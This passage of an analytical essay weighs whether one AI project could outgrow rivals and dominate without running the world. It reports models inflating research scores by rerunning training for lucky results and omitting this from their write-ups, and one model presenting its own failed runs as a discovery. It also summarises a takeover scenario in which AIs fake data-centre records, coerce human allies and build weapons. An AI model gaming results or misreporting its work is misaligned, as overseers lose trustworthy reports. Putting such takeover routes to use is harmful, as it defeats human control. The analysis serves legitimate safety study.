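Late in the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky complained that Hanson was accusing him of trying to take over the world. He said that if an AI improved itself extremely quickly, and its makers had managed to specify its goals, they would find it hard not to take over. He argued that someone with unlimited power who does nothing has still decided that the sick will stay sick. He added that such power removes the usual excuses for tyranny, because its holder has no need to crush enemies who pose no threat.

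Hanson replied by comparing the situation before anyone has won to a dozen people standing around a magic ring that would make whoever took it invincible. Anyone who expected someone else to take it would have to ask which of the two would use it better, and the others might treat an attempt to take it as an act of war and kill whoever tried. Hanson approved of Yudkowsky's planning for such a situation, but thought the situation too unlikely to deserve much of the world's attention.

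Yudkowsky's argument assumes a takeoff, so it gives no reason to expect one. The ring story strengthens Hanson's objection, because other people might attack a project that was visibly pulling ahead. In the example above, the project needs 10 months to reach parity even against a slow-growing world, which is a long time to go unnoticed.

Like Karnofsky, Yudkowsky doubted that rivalry among AIs would protect people. Rival AIs might trade improvements, stay roughly level and take off together. That would leave humans behind, because improvements to an AI's software don't easily transfer to a brain.

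### Whether improvements spread

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023) scores the predictions from the debate that have since been tested and puts Hanson slightly ahead. Yudkowsky had expected AI designs to differ so much that an improvement to one would rarely help another. Instead, most of the field settled on neural networks, largely of a single design called the transformer, and a better transformer helps with speech, images and text. Yudkowsky had also expected clever algorithms to matter much more than computing power, and guessed that a desktop computer from 2008 could run a mind about as smart as a human's. But progress after 2012 relied on enormous increases in computing power.

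Hanson also made mistakes. He thought Cyc, a huge database of facts entered by hand, was a promising route to AI, and he thought emulated brains were slightly more likely than not to arrive before AI. The evidence on how much AI depends on human knowledge is mixed. In 2017, AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go at a superhuman level in days without studying any human games, which Yudkowsky took as support for his view. Hanson answered that he had always allowed for quick progress by narrow tools. Language models, which are much more general, learn from a large share of everything people have written.

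These results are strong evidence against a "brain in a box in a basement", Yudkowsky's phrase for a superhuman AI that a small team builds on modest hardware. They are weaker evidence against a rich company outgrowing its rivals, because it can buy the computing power. Improvements are easy to transfer between systems, but this helps competitors only if they can find out what the improvements are.

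Forethought's essay describes this spread of technology as the strongest objection to the idea that one country could outgrow the world. In its model, bigger economies grow faster, so any country or group of trading partners with more than half of world output can outgrow the rest. For example, a bloc that started with 60 per cent would grow tenfold in the time the rest of the world grew two and a half times, raising its share to about 86 per cent. The United States has about 25 per cent today, but according to the essay, a lead in AI could plausibly take it past half.

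However, followers can copy the leader's technology by spying, taking robots apart and training their own models on the output of the leader's models. American AI companies would also compete to sell their services abroad, and superhuman AIs might teach German workers to build robots in German factories. The essay concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only if it made a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading. A single company could more easily refuse sales that helped its competitors, but according to the essay, there are other reasons why it is less likely than a country to outgrow the world.

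In the LessWrong discussion of the essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, a commenter expects copying to become much harder once AIs do the research, because no human would know the important secrets and there would be nobody to bribe or recruit. The commenter thinks that even a small nation with a large enough head start could outgrow the world, provided that nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. Those are big conditions, since a country about to outgrow the others would give them a strong reason to do both.

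### A simple core of intelligence

Steven Byrnes rejects Hanson's premise that intelligence is a mass of separate modules. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that the human cortex is more or less one learning algorithm, repeated many times, and that the whole brain's design must fit in a fairly small genome. People with the same brain design invented farming, computers and rockets without needing a new module for each. Byrnes infers that intelligence has a "simple(ish) core" that language models lack and that somebody will eventually discover. He thinks that once AI built on this core first looks relevant to human-level AI, perhaps 30 person-years of work or less would make it superintelligent, and that it might need no more computing power than a gaming PC.

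If Byrnes is right, thousands of good modules wouldn't protect the rest of the world, because the new AI could learn to do what each of them does. Byrnes admits that such profitable discoveries rarely go unnoticed for long, although people took a surprisingly long time to put wheels on suitcases. The low cost would also help rivals, since tens of thousands of groups could use the method once it was known. The first project's lead would therefore last only as long as its secret, unless it acted quickly.

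Byrnes also expected language models to remain helpful research tools, like search engines, and never to become autonomous researchers. The Navier–Stokes proof makes this harder to believe. If existing AIs can help find the simple core, every leading laboratory will be searching for it with similar tools, so it is less likely that only one of them will find it.

### The lead and the doubling time

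Hanson compares a project with the whole world, but the project's nearest competitor may matter more. In January 2026, the AI researcher Beren Millidge proposed that a self-improving AI can gain a decisive lead only if its capability doubles in much less time than its lead over the closest competitor. If the lead is $L$ weeks and capability doubles every $T$ weeks, the leader is ahead by a factor of $2^{L/T}$. The table applies this formula to a leader and one follower that takes the same path 13 weeks later.

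| Doubling time | Leader's capability as a multiple of the follower's | Leader's share of their combined capability |
|---|---|---|
| 13 weeks | 2 | 67% |
| 1 month | 8 | 89% |
| 1 week | 8,192 | 99.99% |

If each round of improvement brings less than the one before, the follower gradually catches up.

Millidge leans weakly against the idea that one project could gain a decisive lead. Yudkowsky's early scenarios assumed doubling times of seconds to hours, but training a new model now commonly takes three to six months, so a 13-week lead may not be long enough to train even one. Companies also need months or years to obtain more chips and electricity. An AI that could learn continuously, without retraining, might improve much faster, and Millidge admits that nobody knows how far this could go.

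The leader would also have to turn its advantage into domination before the others caught up. Millidge thinks a cyberattack on competing laboratories might be quick enough, but that winning political power or buying up all the computing power would probably take too long.

The followers could also join forces. Millidge compares this with strategy games such as *Civilization*, in which the biggest player grows fastest and ought to win, but human opponents see the danger and form an alliance. The number of followers needed to match the leader equals the factor in the table, so two would be enough with a doubling time of 13 weeks, but 8,192 would be needed with a doubling time of one week.

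## Does preventing rivals require running the world?

A project that pulled thousands of times ahead of its followers might still be hopeless at running an economy. Many critics of AI takeover think this alone would stop it from ruling. Written out in full, their argument is:

1. No agent can administer the world.
2. An agent that cannot administer the world cannot prevent rivals from arising.
3. Therefore no agent can dominate the world.

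The argument is valid. Economists have argued about the first premise for a century, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give reasons to think AI could weaken it. Critics rarely state the second, the linking premise. The subtitle of FEE's article says that robots "will not take over the world and run everything", as though taking over the world and running everything were a single achievement.

Lee came closer to linking preventing rivals with running the world in another article for Understanding AI. He wrote that nobody can control the world without manpower, infrastructure and natural resources, and that a rogue AI would start without control of any of them. This is a sensible point, but it doesn't show that preventing rivals requires running the world. A general needs fuel for an army but doesn't have to manage the oil industry, and an AI could likewise need these resources without having to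 run the industries that supply them.

Suppose, very roughly, that administration can be measured. Let $W$ be the amount needed to run the whole world, $c$ the most that an agent can carry out, and $m$ the least that it must carry out to dominate. The objections from knowledge and coordination are meant to show that $c < W$, but an agent is unable to dominate only if $c < m$. The second inequality follows from the first given the linking premise that $m = W$. If $m$ is instead no more than an ordinary government or a large company manages today, an agent could fail completely at planning the world economy and still dominate.

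### What a ruler can afford to neglect

An agent that wants only to stay supreme can let factories make things nobody wants and whole regions go hungry, as long as it keeps what it needs to stop a challenger. Human rulers have come close to this. Acemoglu points out that Stalin had enough information during the Ukrainian famine and used it to extract grain. Stalin stayed in power even though millions of people died.

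An agent that prevents rivals also doesn't have to interfere with most people. Nearly everyone lacks the computers, money or skill to build a rival AI, so the agent could leave them to trade and farm as they pleased, as Bostrom's background enforcer would.

Karnofsky describes how AIs might win without governing anybody first. By "defeat" he means that humans end up "killed, enslaved or forcibly contained". In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, he supposes that an AI about as capable as a person takes $10^{30}$ computer operations to train and $10^{14}$ operations per second to run. The computers that trained it could then run it for

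$$\frac{10^{30}}{10^{14}} = 10^{16} \text{ seconds},$$

or roughly 300 million years. Divided among copies, that is 300 million AIs working for a year, more than a hundred times the number of people in the American armed forces and reserves. The copies could earn money and rent more computers, so their numbers might keep growing.

These AIs would be easy to switch off if they all sat in a few known buildings, so Karnofsky thinks they would need a "headquarters", meaning property where they could run servers and factories without interference. They might pay or threaten human allies to rent it for them, or fake the records of a company's data centre so that it seemed to be doing its normal work. Once the headquarters had enough weapons, other countries might hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries now. The AIs could then build up military equipment, develop biological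 weapons or break into everyone else's computers. In this account, the AIs need to run something more like a company with an army, while people go on running the economy until they lose.

Lee replied to Karnofsky in the comments under the Understanding AI article. He imagined an AI with a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million workers, and asked what it would do. He argued that a large factory would need a permit, and local officials would want to meet the chief executive. The workers would notice that they were building killer robots, and some would tell the government. A deserted Pacific island would need ports and airports before anyone could build a factory there. Small secret workshops could make rifles but not the heavy equipment that a world war requires.

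This is a good objection to a secret build-up, but it has little bearing on whether a conqueror must govern, because it relies on other governments still working and stepping in. It also depends on armies keeping AI away from their weapons. Lee agreed with another commenter that people would be in trouble if they put AI in charge of everything and it turned against them. He proposed not giving AI control of weapons and key infrastructure.

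Karnofsky's account also has a gap, because it ends when humans have lost. A dominant agent must then stay supreme, including against internal rivals. The account makes it plausible that winning doesn't require running the world, but it leaves open how much of the world the winner would have to run to stay supreme.

### Supplies, searches and obedience

The case for the linking premise starts from a claim that Grace (2022) argues for in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, that people get most of their power from the society around them. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann among them. If an AI's power also came mainly from dealing with society, it would depend on what society allowed the AI to do. An AI conqueror might still need society for supplies, information about rivals, and people to carry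 out its orders.

An AI runs on chips and electricity, which come from a very large economy. Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation organization METR, discussed this dependence with Lee in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*. Cotra guesses that sustaining the existing AIs now takes tens of millions of people. Lee points out that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because so much of the knowledge is tacit. This dependence is the best reason to think that $m$ is large, and at present it rules out a takeover that kills everyone or wrecks industry. But a ruler can need an economy without directing it. Cotra writes in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that AIs could plausibly take over and keep firm control while still depending on people for important physical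 work. A ruler could buy chips, or tax the companies that make them, and leave those companies to find their own suppliers. It would have to avoid ruining them, which limits how much collapse it could tolerate.

A ruler also has to find its rivals, and it may have to do so without the local knowledge that Hayek thought no central authority could collect. Drago thinks central control would mean filming every street, recording everyone's conversations, planting informers in cafés and perhaps monitoring people's brains. How much of this a ruler would need depends on how much computing power a rival requires. If a rival needs a huge data centre, the ruler can watch chip factories and large power connections. If Byrnes is right that a superintelligence might run on a gaming PC, the ruler would have to search people's homes. That would still be policing rather than planning, but on a scale no state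 has managed. A ruler that doesn't mind mistakes has an easier job, since it can shut down ten thousand data centres to stop the one that hosts a rival. It can't do this so freely if its own chips and spare parts come from companies that need those data centres.

In The New Atlantis' *AI Can't Beat Stupid*, Adam Elkus objects that orders need people to carry them out, and people can lie, stall or refuse. His main example is Vladimir Putin, who planned the 2022 invasion of Ukraine largely in secret and relied on subordinates who told him what he wanted to hear. He also cites Uber and Lyft drivers who banded together to trick the software that manages them into raising fares. An AI without a body would face the same trouble with everyone it used. Managing these people would be like running an army and a police force, which existing states do, often badly. False information helped to spoil Putin's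 attempt to conquer another country, but he was still ruling Russia when Elkus wrote. An AI with dependable machines could do without most of these people, and Elkus grants that his points don't decisively refute the takeover scenarios.

Automation would reduce the need for people's supplies and obedience, so it matters how soon it comes. Cotra thinks it more likely than not that within ten years AIs and their robots could keep themselves going if every human died. Lee puts the chance of this within twenty years at under 10 per cent, and his median estimate is fifty years. He points out that robots wear out, and that a company he visited that makes simple delivery robots grew much more slowly than he had expected.

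A ruler might be able to run a society before full automation. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* predicts that, before robots can do all the work, people will wear cameras and microphones while an AI tells them what to do. Lee agrees that an AI could in principle run a society this way a decade or more before robots could replace people, although he hopes nobody would put up with it. He thinks it would take tens of millions of people, because some work has to be done on site, such as at a mine in Chile or up a telephone pole. Cotra thinks a few thousand people might be enough if millions of robots did the rest. At that point, she says, a small number of coerced people or willing defectors could matter a lot. Later still, according to Planned Obsolescence, every country would rely on a fully automated military, and AIs that wanted to take over could do so trivially.

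### The American nuclear monopoly

From July 1945 to August 1949, the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons. Despite this advantage, it did not govern the world, and it failed to stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb.

The monopoly did bring some restraint. *The Soviet Union versus the United States*, a book chapter, recounts that Stalin gave up his request for an occupation zone in Japan, removed his troops from Iran and dropped his demands on Turkey. In June 1948 he cut the land routes to the western-occupied parts of Berlin, but when the Americans got round the blockade he accepted defeat rather than escalate. The chapter attributes this caution partly to fear of the bomb, but notes that there is little direct evidence of this from the Berlin crisis. Threats worked less well in negotiations. According to American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy*,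 Secretary of State James Byrnes warned the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, that he might pull an atomic bomb out of his hip pocket, and Molotov responded with dismissive jokes.

Much of the American failure came from a lack of ability. The United States had two warheads in 1945, nine in 1946, thirteen in 1947 and fifty in 1948. Planners estimated that defeating the Soviet Union would take about four hundred, according to American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002). From 1946 until mid-1948, only thirty to thirty-five bombers could carry the weapons, and in 1948 a crew of thirty-nine needed nearly two days to assemble one bomb. When General Curtis LeMay ordered a practice attack late that year, no crew hit its target. They typically missed by about 10,000 feet, too far for a Hiroshima-type bomb to be effective. American officials also thought the Red Army could overrun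 continental Europe in about six months. The United States needed more bombs, better crews and larger armies, but not the power to run the Soviet economy.

The US government also lacked the will. Congress wanted to cut military spending and bring the troops home. President Truman kept the bombs out of military hands in peacetime and hoped for a while that some form of international control would emerge. He said he prayed he would never have to use them again, but that he would if necessary.

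It is hard to tell whether the United States lacked the ability to prevent a nuclear rival or the will to do it. The political scientist George Quester, quoted in the online discussion *USA Declares Nuclear Monopoly After WWII*, says that the Americans who most feared the Soviet Union would be the most reluctant to threaten a preventive war until their own nuclear forces had grown. They thought Stalin might accept the loss of a city or two and still win. So the episode doesn't show what a ruthless government with a thousand bombs would have done.

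The American nuclear monopoly gives more support to the worry about finding rivals. As the historian Michael Gordin recounts in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, the United States had no agents on Soviet soil, while the Soviet Union had several inside the Manhattan Project. American guesses about when the Soviet bomb would arrive ranged from two years to never. In September 1948 the CIA thought the most likely date was mid-1953, but the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. The Americans lacked information about one secret project, and even perfect knowledge of Soviet harvests and consumer goods would not have helped much.

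Leslie Groves, the general who had run the Manhattan Project, made a mistake that resembles the linking premise. He concluded that the ruined Soviet economy couldn't support a new nuclear industry for many years. Gordin says that Groves was right about the obstacles, which included a shortage of uranium and dilapidated heavy industry, but that he hadn't allowed for Stalin. Stalin could force an impoverished country to put the bomb ahead of its people's needs, and he could take factories from Central and Eastern Europe. The Soviet Union was the standard example of a badly planned economy, and it still built the bomb. That project took a great deal of administration, but much less than running the whole economy well would have taken.

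### Controlling one technology

Groves also tried something narrower than war or world government. His organization secretly gained control of 97 per cent of the world's known uranium, most of it from the Belgian Congo. This slowed the Soviet project considerably but didn't stop it, partly because uranium turned out to be fairly common once people looked for it.

In 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations an international authority that would openly prevent rivals by controlling the dangerous parts of atomic energy everywhere, licensing the rest and sending out inspectors. Atomic Archive's *The Beginnings of the Cold War* says the Soviets refused because the plan would have stopped their programme while leaving the Americans well ahead until everyone had settled the details. The plan also required the Soviet Union to give up its veto, and the US Department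 of Energy's history describes it as a dead letter by early 1947. The authority would have run one industry and left farming, housing and most other trade alone, but nobody found out whether running that industry would have been enough to prevent rivals.

Later efforts took a similar approach but had weaker powers. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections of their nuclear material. The inspectors track uranium and plutonium but don't set wages or production targets. According to an Al Jazeera article cited by Lenz, a website that checks claims, nine countries have nuclear weapons and dozens more use nuclear technology for other purposes. So limited controls have coexisted with a great deal of peaceful use, and most countries have not acquired nuclear weapons.

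But controls that left nine states with nuclear weapons would not be enough for an agent that must prevent every rival, since a single well-armed rival might be able to end its supremacy. The controls also relied heavily on consent. Most governments joined the treaty voluntarily, and many had other reasons not to want a bomb. A ruler that nobody had agreed to would have to make up for the missing consent with more surveillance or more force, which might raise $m$ a good deal but still leave it far below $W$.

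The comparison with AI is imperfect, because domination looks easier for an AI than it was for Truman. Bombs can destroy a laboratory but can't find it, whereas an AI that was good at hacking might do both. The United States had no great lead over the Soviet Union in general scientific ability, and its voters were tired of war. An AI might have a much larger lead and no voters to answer to.

Other differences favour the rivals. The Soviet Union took years to turn stolen secrets into a bomb because it still had to build reactors and factories. A group that stole a finished AI could start running it as soon as it had enough chips. A country's first bomb also doesn't help it make much better bombs, while a rival AI might improve itself quickly. The United States already had a huge economy and an army in 1945, while a newly escaped AI would have to build up its own resources and forces.

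### Limits on what a ruler could achieve

Even without the premise that preventing rivals requires running the world, the objections from knowledge and coordination are relevant to what life under a singleton would be like. The Regulatory Review's *Taking AI Ignorance Seriously* summarizes an argument by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein that AI planners would fail because they could never collect enough data to make accurate predictions. Sunstein gives a coin toss as an example of an outcome that depends on too many variables. If he is right, a ruler could hold every weapon on Earth and still be unable to predict the effects of a new tax or product.

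The distinction between preventing rivals and running the world matters most to people who would welcome a well-meaning singleton. Some of the benefits they might hope for, such as an end to wars and engineered plagues, come from prevention. A singleton could provide these without knowing what everyone wants, so Hayek's argument hardly affects them. Other benefits, such as giving each person the goods and work that suit them best, would require the singleton to direct production. Hayek's argument is a serious objection to these, and anyone who defends a singleton because it would plan the economy brilliantly has to answer it.

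Drago adds that the surveillance needed for central control would remain in place if a person or an AI with worse aims captured the system. Central control would therefore mean accepting a risk of tyranny in exchange for benefits that might never arrive.

The same limits are little comfort if the ruler is hostile, since they suggest that people would live with shortages as well as without freedom. But the people who keep the power stations and chip factories working could bargain with the ruler for as long as it couldn't replace them. It would have a selfish reason to keep them alive and reasonably cooperative, though that reason would weaken as robots took over the work.

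## Could one AI project gain a large enough lead today?

An agent that let other people run farms and factories would still need a large lead over anyone who might stop it. Hanson doubts that any single project can gain one, because outsiders will make or copy most of the same improvements. For years the debate relied largely on analogies with blacksmiths and chimpanzees. By late 2026 there was more direct evidence, as several companies were releasing comparable models every few weeks and some had begun to estimate how much of their research was being done by AI.

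A rough model shows what to look for. Let $L$ be a leader's lead over its closest follower, counted in months of the follower's normal progress. Suppose that each month of lead makes the leader's research faster by a fraction $r$, because it has a better AI to do the research with. Suppose also that the follower makes up a fraction $c$ of the lead each month by copying, hiring away staff or having the same ideas. Then

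$$\frac{dL}{dt} = (r - c)L.$$

With $r = 0.05$ and $c = 0.2$, the lead halves about every 4.6 months. With $r = 0.3$ and $c = 0.1$, it doubles about every 3.5 months. For the lead to keep growing, $r$ must stay above $c$. Rapid progress doesn't show that $r$ is above $c$, since every company can speed up while the gap between them closes.

### How close the leading companies are

The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Mantell and Stewart reported in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that in October 2026 five models from three companies were within three points of one another. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 shared the top score of 169, and Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon had 166. That gap is small, because Epoch's own revisions can be as large. Lee reported a score of 166 for Astra in *GPT-6 Astra leads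 on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, and Epoch later raised it to 169.

Anthropic then briefly took the lead. Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, set a record of 174, which Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe in *The Epoch Brief* as higher than the earlier trend would have predicted. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which covers the safety of its next models, is dated 17 November. Two days later, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #195* (2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra matched Fable on the index. So the top score rose by five points in less than a month, but OpenAI and Anthropic were level both before and after. Someone who looked only at the top score might have mistaken the faster progress for the start of a runaway.

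Google's recovery is probably better evidence for Hanson. The company had not released a new model above its Flash range for more than seven months, and in early September its best recent Flash model scored 157 on Epoch's index. Google then released Gemini 4 Argon. On a separate index described in Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the model equalled GPT-6 Astra and scored 23 points more than Google's previous large model. A company could therefore fall well behind for months and catch up with one release, which suggests that $c$ was high. But Google is one of the richest companies and designs its own chips, so a smaller follower might not have caught up.

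Mathematics shows the same pattern. OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September. In November, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Mowshowitz noted in *AI #196* (2026) that Google was also producing proofs by then. If one company had been getting further ahead, its competitors would have struggled to follow it into a new field within weeks.

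### What a tie on an index can hide

Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did equally well in a test of actual work, where companies that are level on an index may be far apart. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) describes giving six models eleven tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. Each model had about the same background information as a new employee and one attempt at each task, with no human help. The graders used the standards they apply to colleagues. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65 per cent of the requirements on average.

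A score of 65 per cent is still a failing score, because Epoch would have rejected or revised the work if an employee had handed it in. In one pilot experiment, Astra set an output limit so low that 22 per cent of its runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented those failures as an important discovery about the models it was testing.

Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models in November. GPT-6.2 Astra again averaged 65 per cent, but Fable 5.2 scored 17 points more, although the two roughly tied on the index. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the standard for employees. A tie had become a sizeable gap in about a month. A runaway lead would produce this sort of change early on, but it could also be partly luck. In a test with eleven equally weighted tasks, two tasks that one model completed and the other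 failed entirely would account for 18 points.

The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a paid professional. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported scores of 15.8 per cent for Anthropic's Fable 5 and 6.3 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. When Anthropic announced Fable 5.2 in November, it reported 41.3 per cent for the new model and about 21 per cent for GPT-6 Astra.

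| Measure (2026) | Anthropic's best tested model | OpenAI's best tested model |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index, October | 169 | 169 |
| Epoch Capabilities Index, November | 174 | about 174 |
| Epoch's own work, October | 65% | 65% |
| Epoch's own work, November | 82% | 65% |
| Freelance projects, July | 15.8% | 6.3% |
| Freelance projects, November | 41.3% | about 21% |

Anthropic's lead in freelance work roughly doubled in percentage points, from 9.5 to 20, but shrank as a ratio, from about 2.5 to about 2. The November comparison also leaves out GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out a week later. Fable 5.2 beat Anthropic's own Opus 5.5 by about as much as it beat OpenAI's model, so the gap may reflect one unusually good model more than a company-wide lead.

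Other tests rank the models differently. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, put GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from eleven fields, including chip design, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, though they thought it was bad at software engineering. Lee had found a similar split between the previous models, with GPT-6 Astra ahead in mathematics and Fable 5.1 in software. An agent seeking domination would need a large lead in something like hacking or AI research rather than the best average, and a combined score could hide such a lead.

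Public comparisons also leave out the models that matter most, because outsiders can't rank models they can't use. Early in November, a research system using an unreleased Anthropic model settled a conjecture about quantum computing that had been open since 2008 (Linford, *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles*, 2026). Release dates don't reliably show who is ahead either, because a company that finishes a model in June and tests it until September will look level with one that finishes in August and releases within weeks. Companies also have commercial reasons to answer each other's releases. *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models* (Forlini, 2026) described Fable 5.2's release as part of an industry price war. OpenAI may have had GPT-6.2 nearly ready when Fable 5.2 came out, so the eight days between them don't show how long OpenAI would need to catch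 up with a real breakthrough.

### The followers half a year behind

The makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are behind the leading companies. Mantell and Stewart report that in cybersecurity the best of these models, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about the same as the best closed models of six or seven months earlier. It scored 160 on a cybersecurity version of Epoch's index, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 171. Some of the scores are based on only a few tests.

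An AI project half a year behind the leader can still be dangerous. In a controlled test, GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about \$1,000 each by studying security patches that had not yet reached users and working out which flaws they fixed. A would-be ruler with a six-month lead would therefore face many people able to break into ordinary software. That helps rivals survive, but it also gives defenders more attacks to stop.

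Whether six months is enough also depends on how fast the leader improves, as Millidge argued. A thousandfold advantage takes about ten doublings. To gain it with a lead of 28 weeks, the leader would have to double its capability in less than three weeks, and with a lead of eight days, in about 19 hours. Bogaart and colleagues report that the amount of AI computing capacity added each quarter doubles only every nine months, so an advantage gained that quickly would have to come almost entirely from better software.

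Catching up is harder for some followers than for others because chips are unevenly distributed. Since 2022, 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. If American companies kept their methods secret, Chinese developers would have to rediscover them with far less computing power. This makes a lasting American lead more plausible than a lasting lead for any one American company, since several American companies share the 72 per cent.

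### Whether AI speeds up its own developer

The argument that one project could gain a runaway lead depends on AI speeding up its developer's own research. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* assumes that the first companies to automate AI research stand to gain a decisive advantage, and so have a strong incentive to remove people from the process. They would gain that advantage only if automation speeds up progress and competitors can't soon do the same.

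AI already does some of the work of AI research. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in *Import AI 455* (2026) that most of the people he meets at leading laboratories now write code entirely through AI systems. He concluded that AI had automated a major component of AI research and was speeding up everyone who works on it. There is good evidence for the automation, but the claim about speed needs more support, because writing code may not be what limits the pace of research.

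In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervised the work. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, which may overrate Claude's contribution, and Anthropic has reasons to prefer a high figure because it is preparing to sell shares.

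Even an accurate share would not be a speed-up. Suppose that the 26 per cent took no time at all and the remaining work took as long as before. By the reasoning behind Amdahl's law, the whole would go at most

$$\frac{1}{1 - 0.26} \approx 1.35$$

times as fast. At 90 per cent the limit would be ten times. AI also helps people with the work they still lead, so the true figure could be higher, but some of what Claude leads may be work that nobody would otherwise have bothered to do. The growth from under 1 per cent to 26 per cent in six months is more striking than the level.

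In October, Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more computing power and investment in the organization.

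This concerns progress itself, which is closer to $r$ than a share of work is. It could still miss a speed-up. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, a steady rate might mean that AI's help was only offsetting the growing difficulty. Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, soon gave a different account. In an interview that The News International reported on 29 November, he called recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) a major factor in the company's recent gains.

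The situation may have changed in the weeks between the October analysis and the interview, or Kavukcuoglu may have used "recursive self-improvement" to mean any use of AI in research, including uses that the analysis found made little difference overall. The analysis deserves more weight than his remark because it reports what the company measured. But if Kavukcuoglu was right, that would help Hanson's critics less than it seems, because Google would be getting the same kind of help from its AI as Anthropic gets from Claude, and neither would gain on the other.

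Linford also reports that evaluators judged Anthropic's pace to have doubled. If Anthropic had doubled its pace and OpenAI had not, Anthropic should have started to pull ahead of OpenAI. By mid-November it had not done so on Epoch's index, although perhaps it had on Epoch's own work.

### Can an AI invent a better way to train AI?

A more direct test is to ask an AI to make the kind of discovery that advances the field. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch's attempt to do this. Epoch picked a recent human-written paper that two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had never seen. The paper introduced a training technique in which an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Epoch gave each model 3,000 hours of computing on specialized chips, without internet access, and asked it to invent its own technique that would beat a strong existing method. Epoch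 then compared the models' gains with those in the paper.

On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of the human technique's gain. But it made training much slower, and at equal running times the figure fell to 15 per cent. Even that gain apparently came from adapting older methods. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

Both models also made their results look better than they were. They repeated almost identical training runs until chance produced a good score, and their records show that they knew this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of a model). Its write-up barely mentioned the repeats, and Sol's left them out. A company that used these models as researchers would have to check all their work, which would use up some of the time saved.

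Newer models with prior knowledge of the human technique did better but still didn't match the paper's result. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the technique. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it but stopped after several bad results. So the models were held back by difficulty making a known idea work, as well as by a lack of ideas.

Other tests had similar results. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two case studies in which agents worked on unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. When Epoch tested models on its own work in November, the models reused existing ideas on research tasks and tended to stick with their first attempts.

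All this is evidence that $r$ was still low in 2026, which supports Hanson's side. But Epoch's test of invention has limits. It used only one discovery, which the researchers chose because it had worked. Human researchers also try many ideas that fail, and few would do well if given a fixed budget and told to produce a publishable technique. The agents also worked alone, while a company can run thousands of them and have its staff pick out the promising ones, as OpenAI did with Navier–Stokes. Better models had replaced both of those Epoch tested by the time the results came out.

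### Forecasts of speed are not forecasts of a lead

People who follow this evidence closely disagree about how fast AI will advance. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published on 13 November, Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away, but changed position largely because AI improved so quickly at mathematics. Mowshowitz wrote a few days later that superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year if trends continued, but also that they might not.

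The researcher Ege Erdil is more doubtful. In a debate Patel published on 27 November, Erdil gave about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median estimate for full automation was 2040.

Mathematics may be a poor guide to AI research, since a computer can check a proof in hours, while checking a training method requires paying to train a model. But if Patel is right and three companies each have superhuman AI researchers by 2028, the world will change very fast and people may well lose control of it, even if no project has outgrown the others. Erdil's slower forecast doesn't rule out a runaway lead either, because a single company might find a decisive method in 2039 and keep it secret.

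Speed matters indirectly. By Millidge's formula, the same delay gives the leader a larger advantage when capability doubles faster, so faster progress for everyone increases the leader's advantage unless the followers also catch up faster. They might, because better AI would help them copy. But some delays, such as the time needed to build a data centre, won't shrink just because research has sped up.

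### What would tell the two possibilities apart

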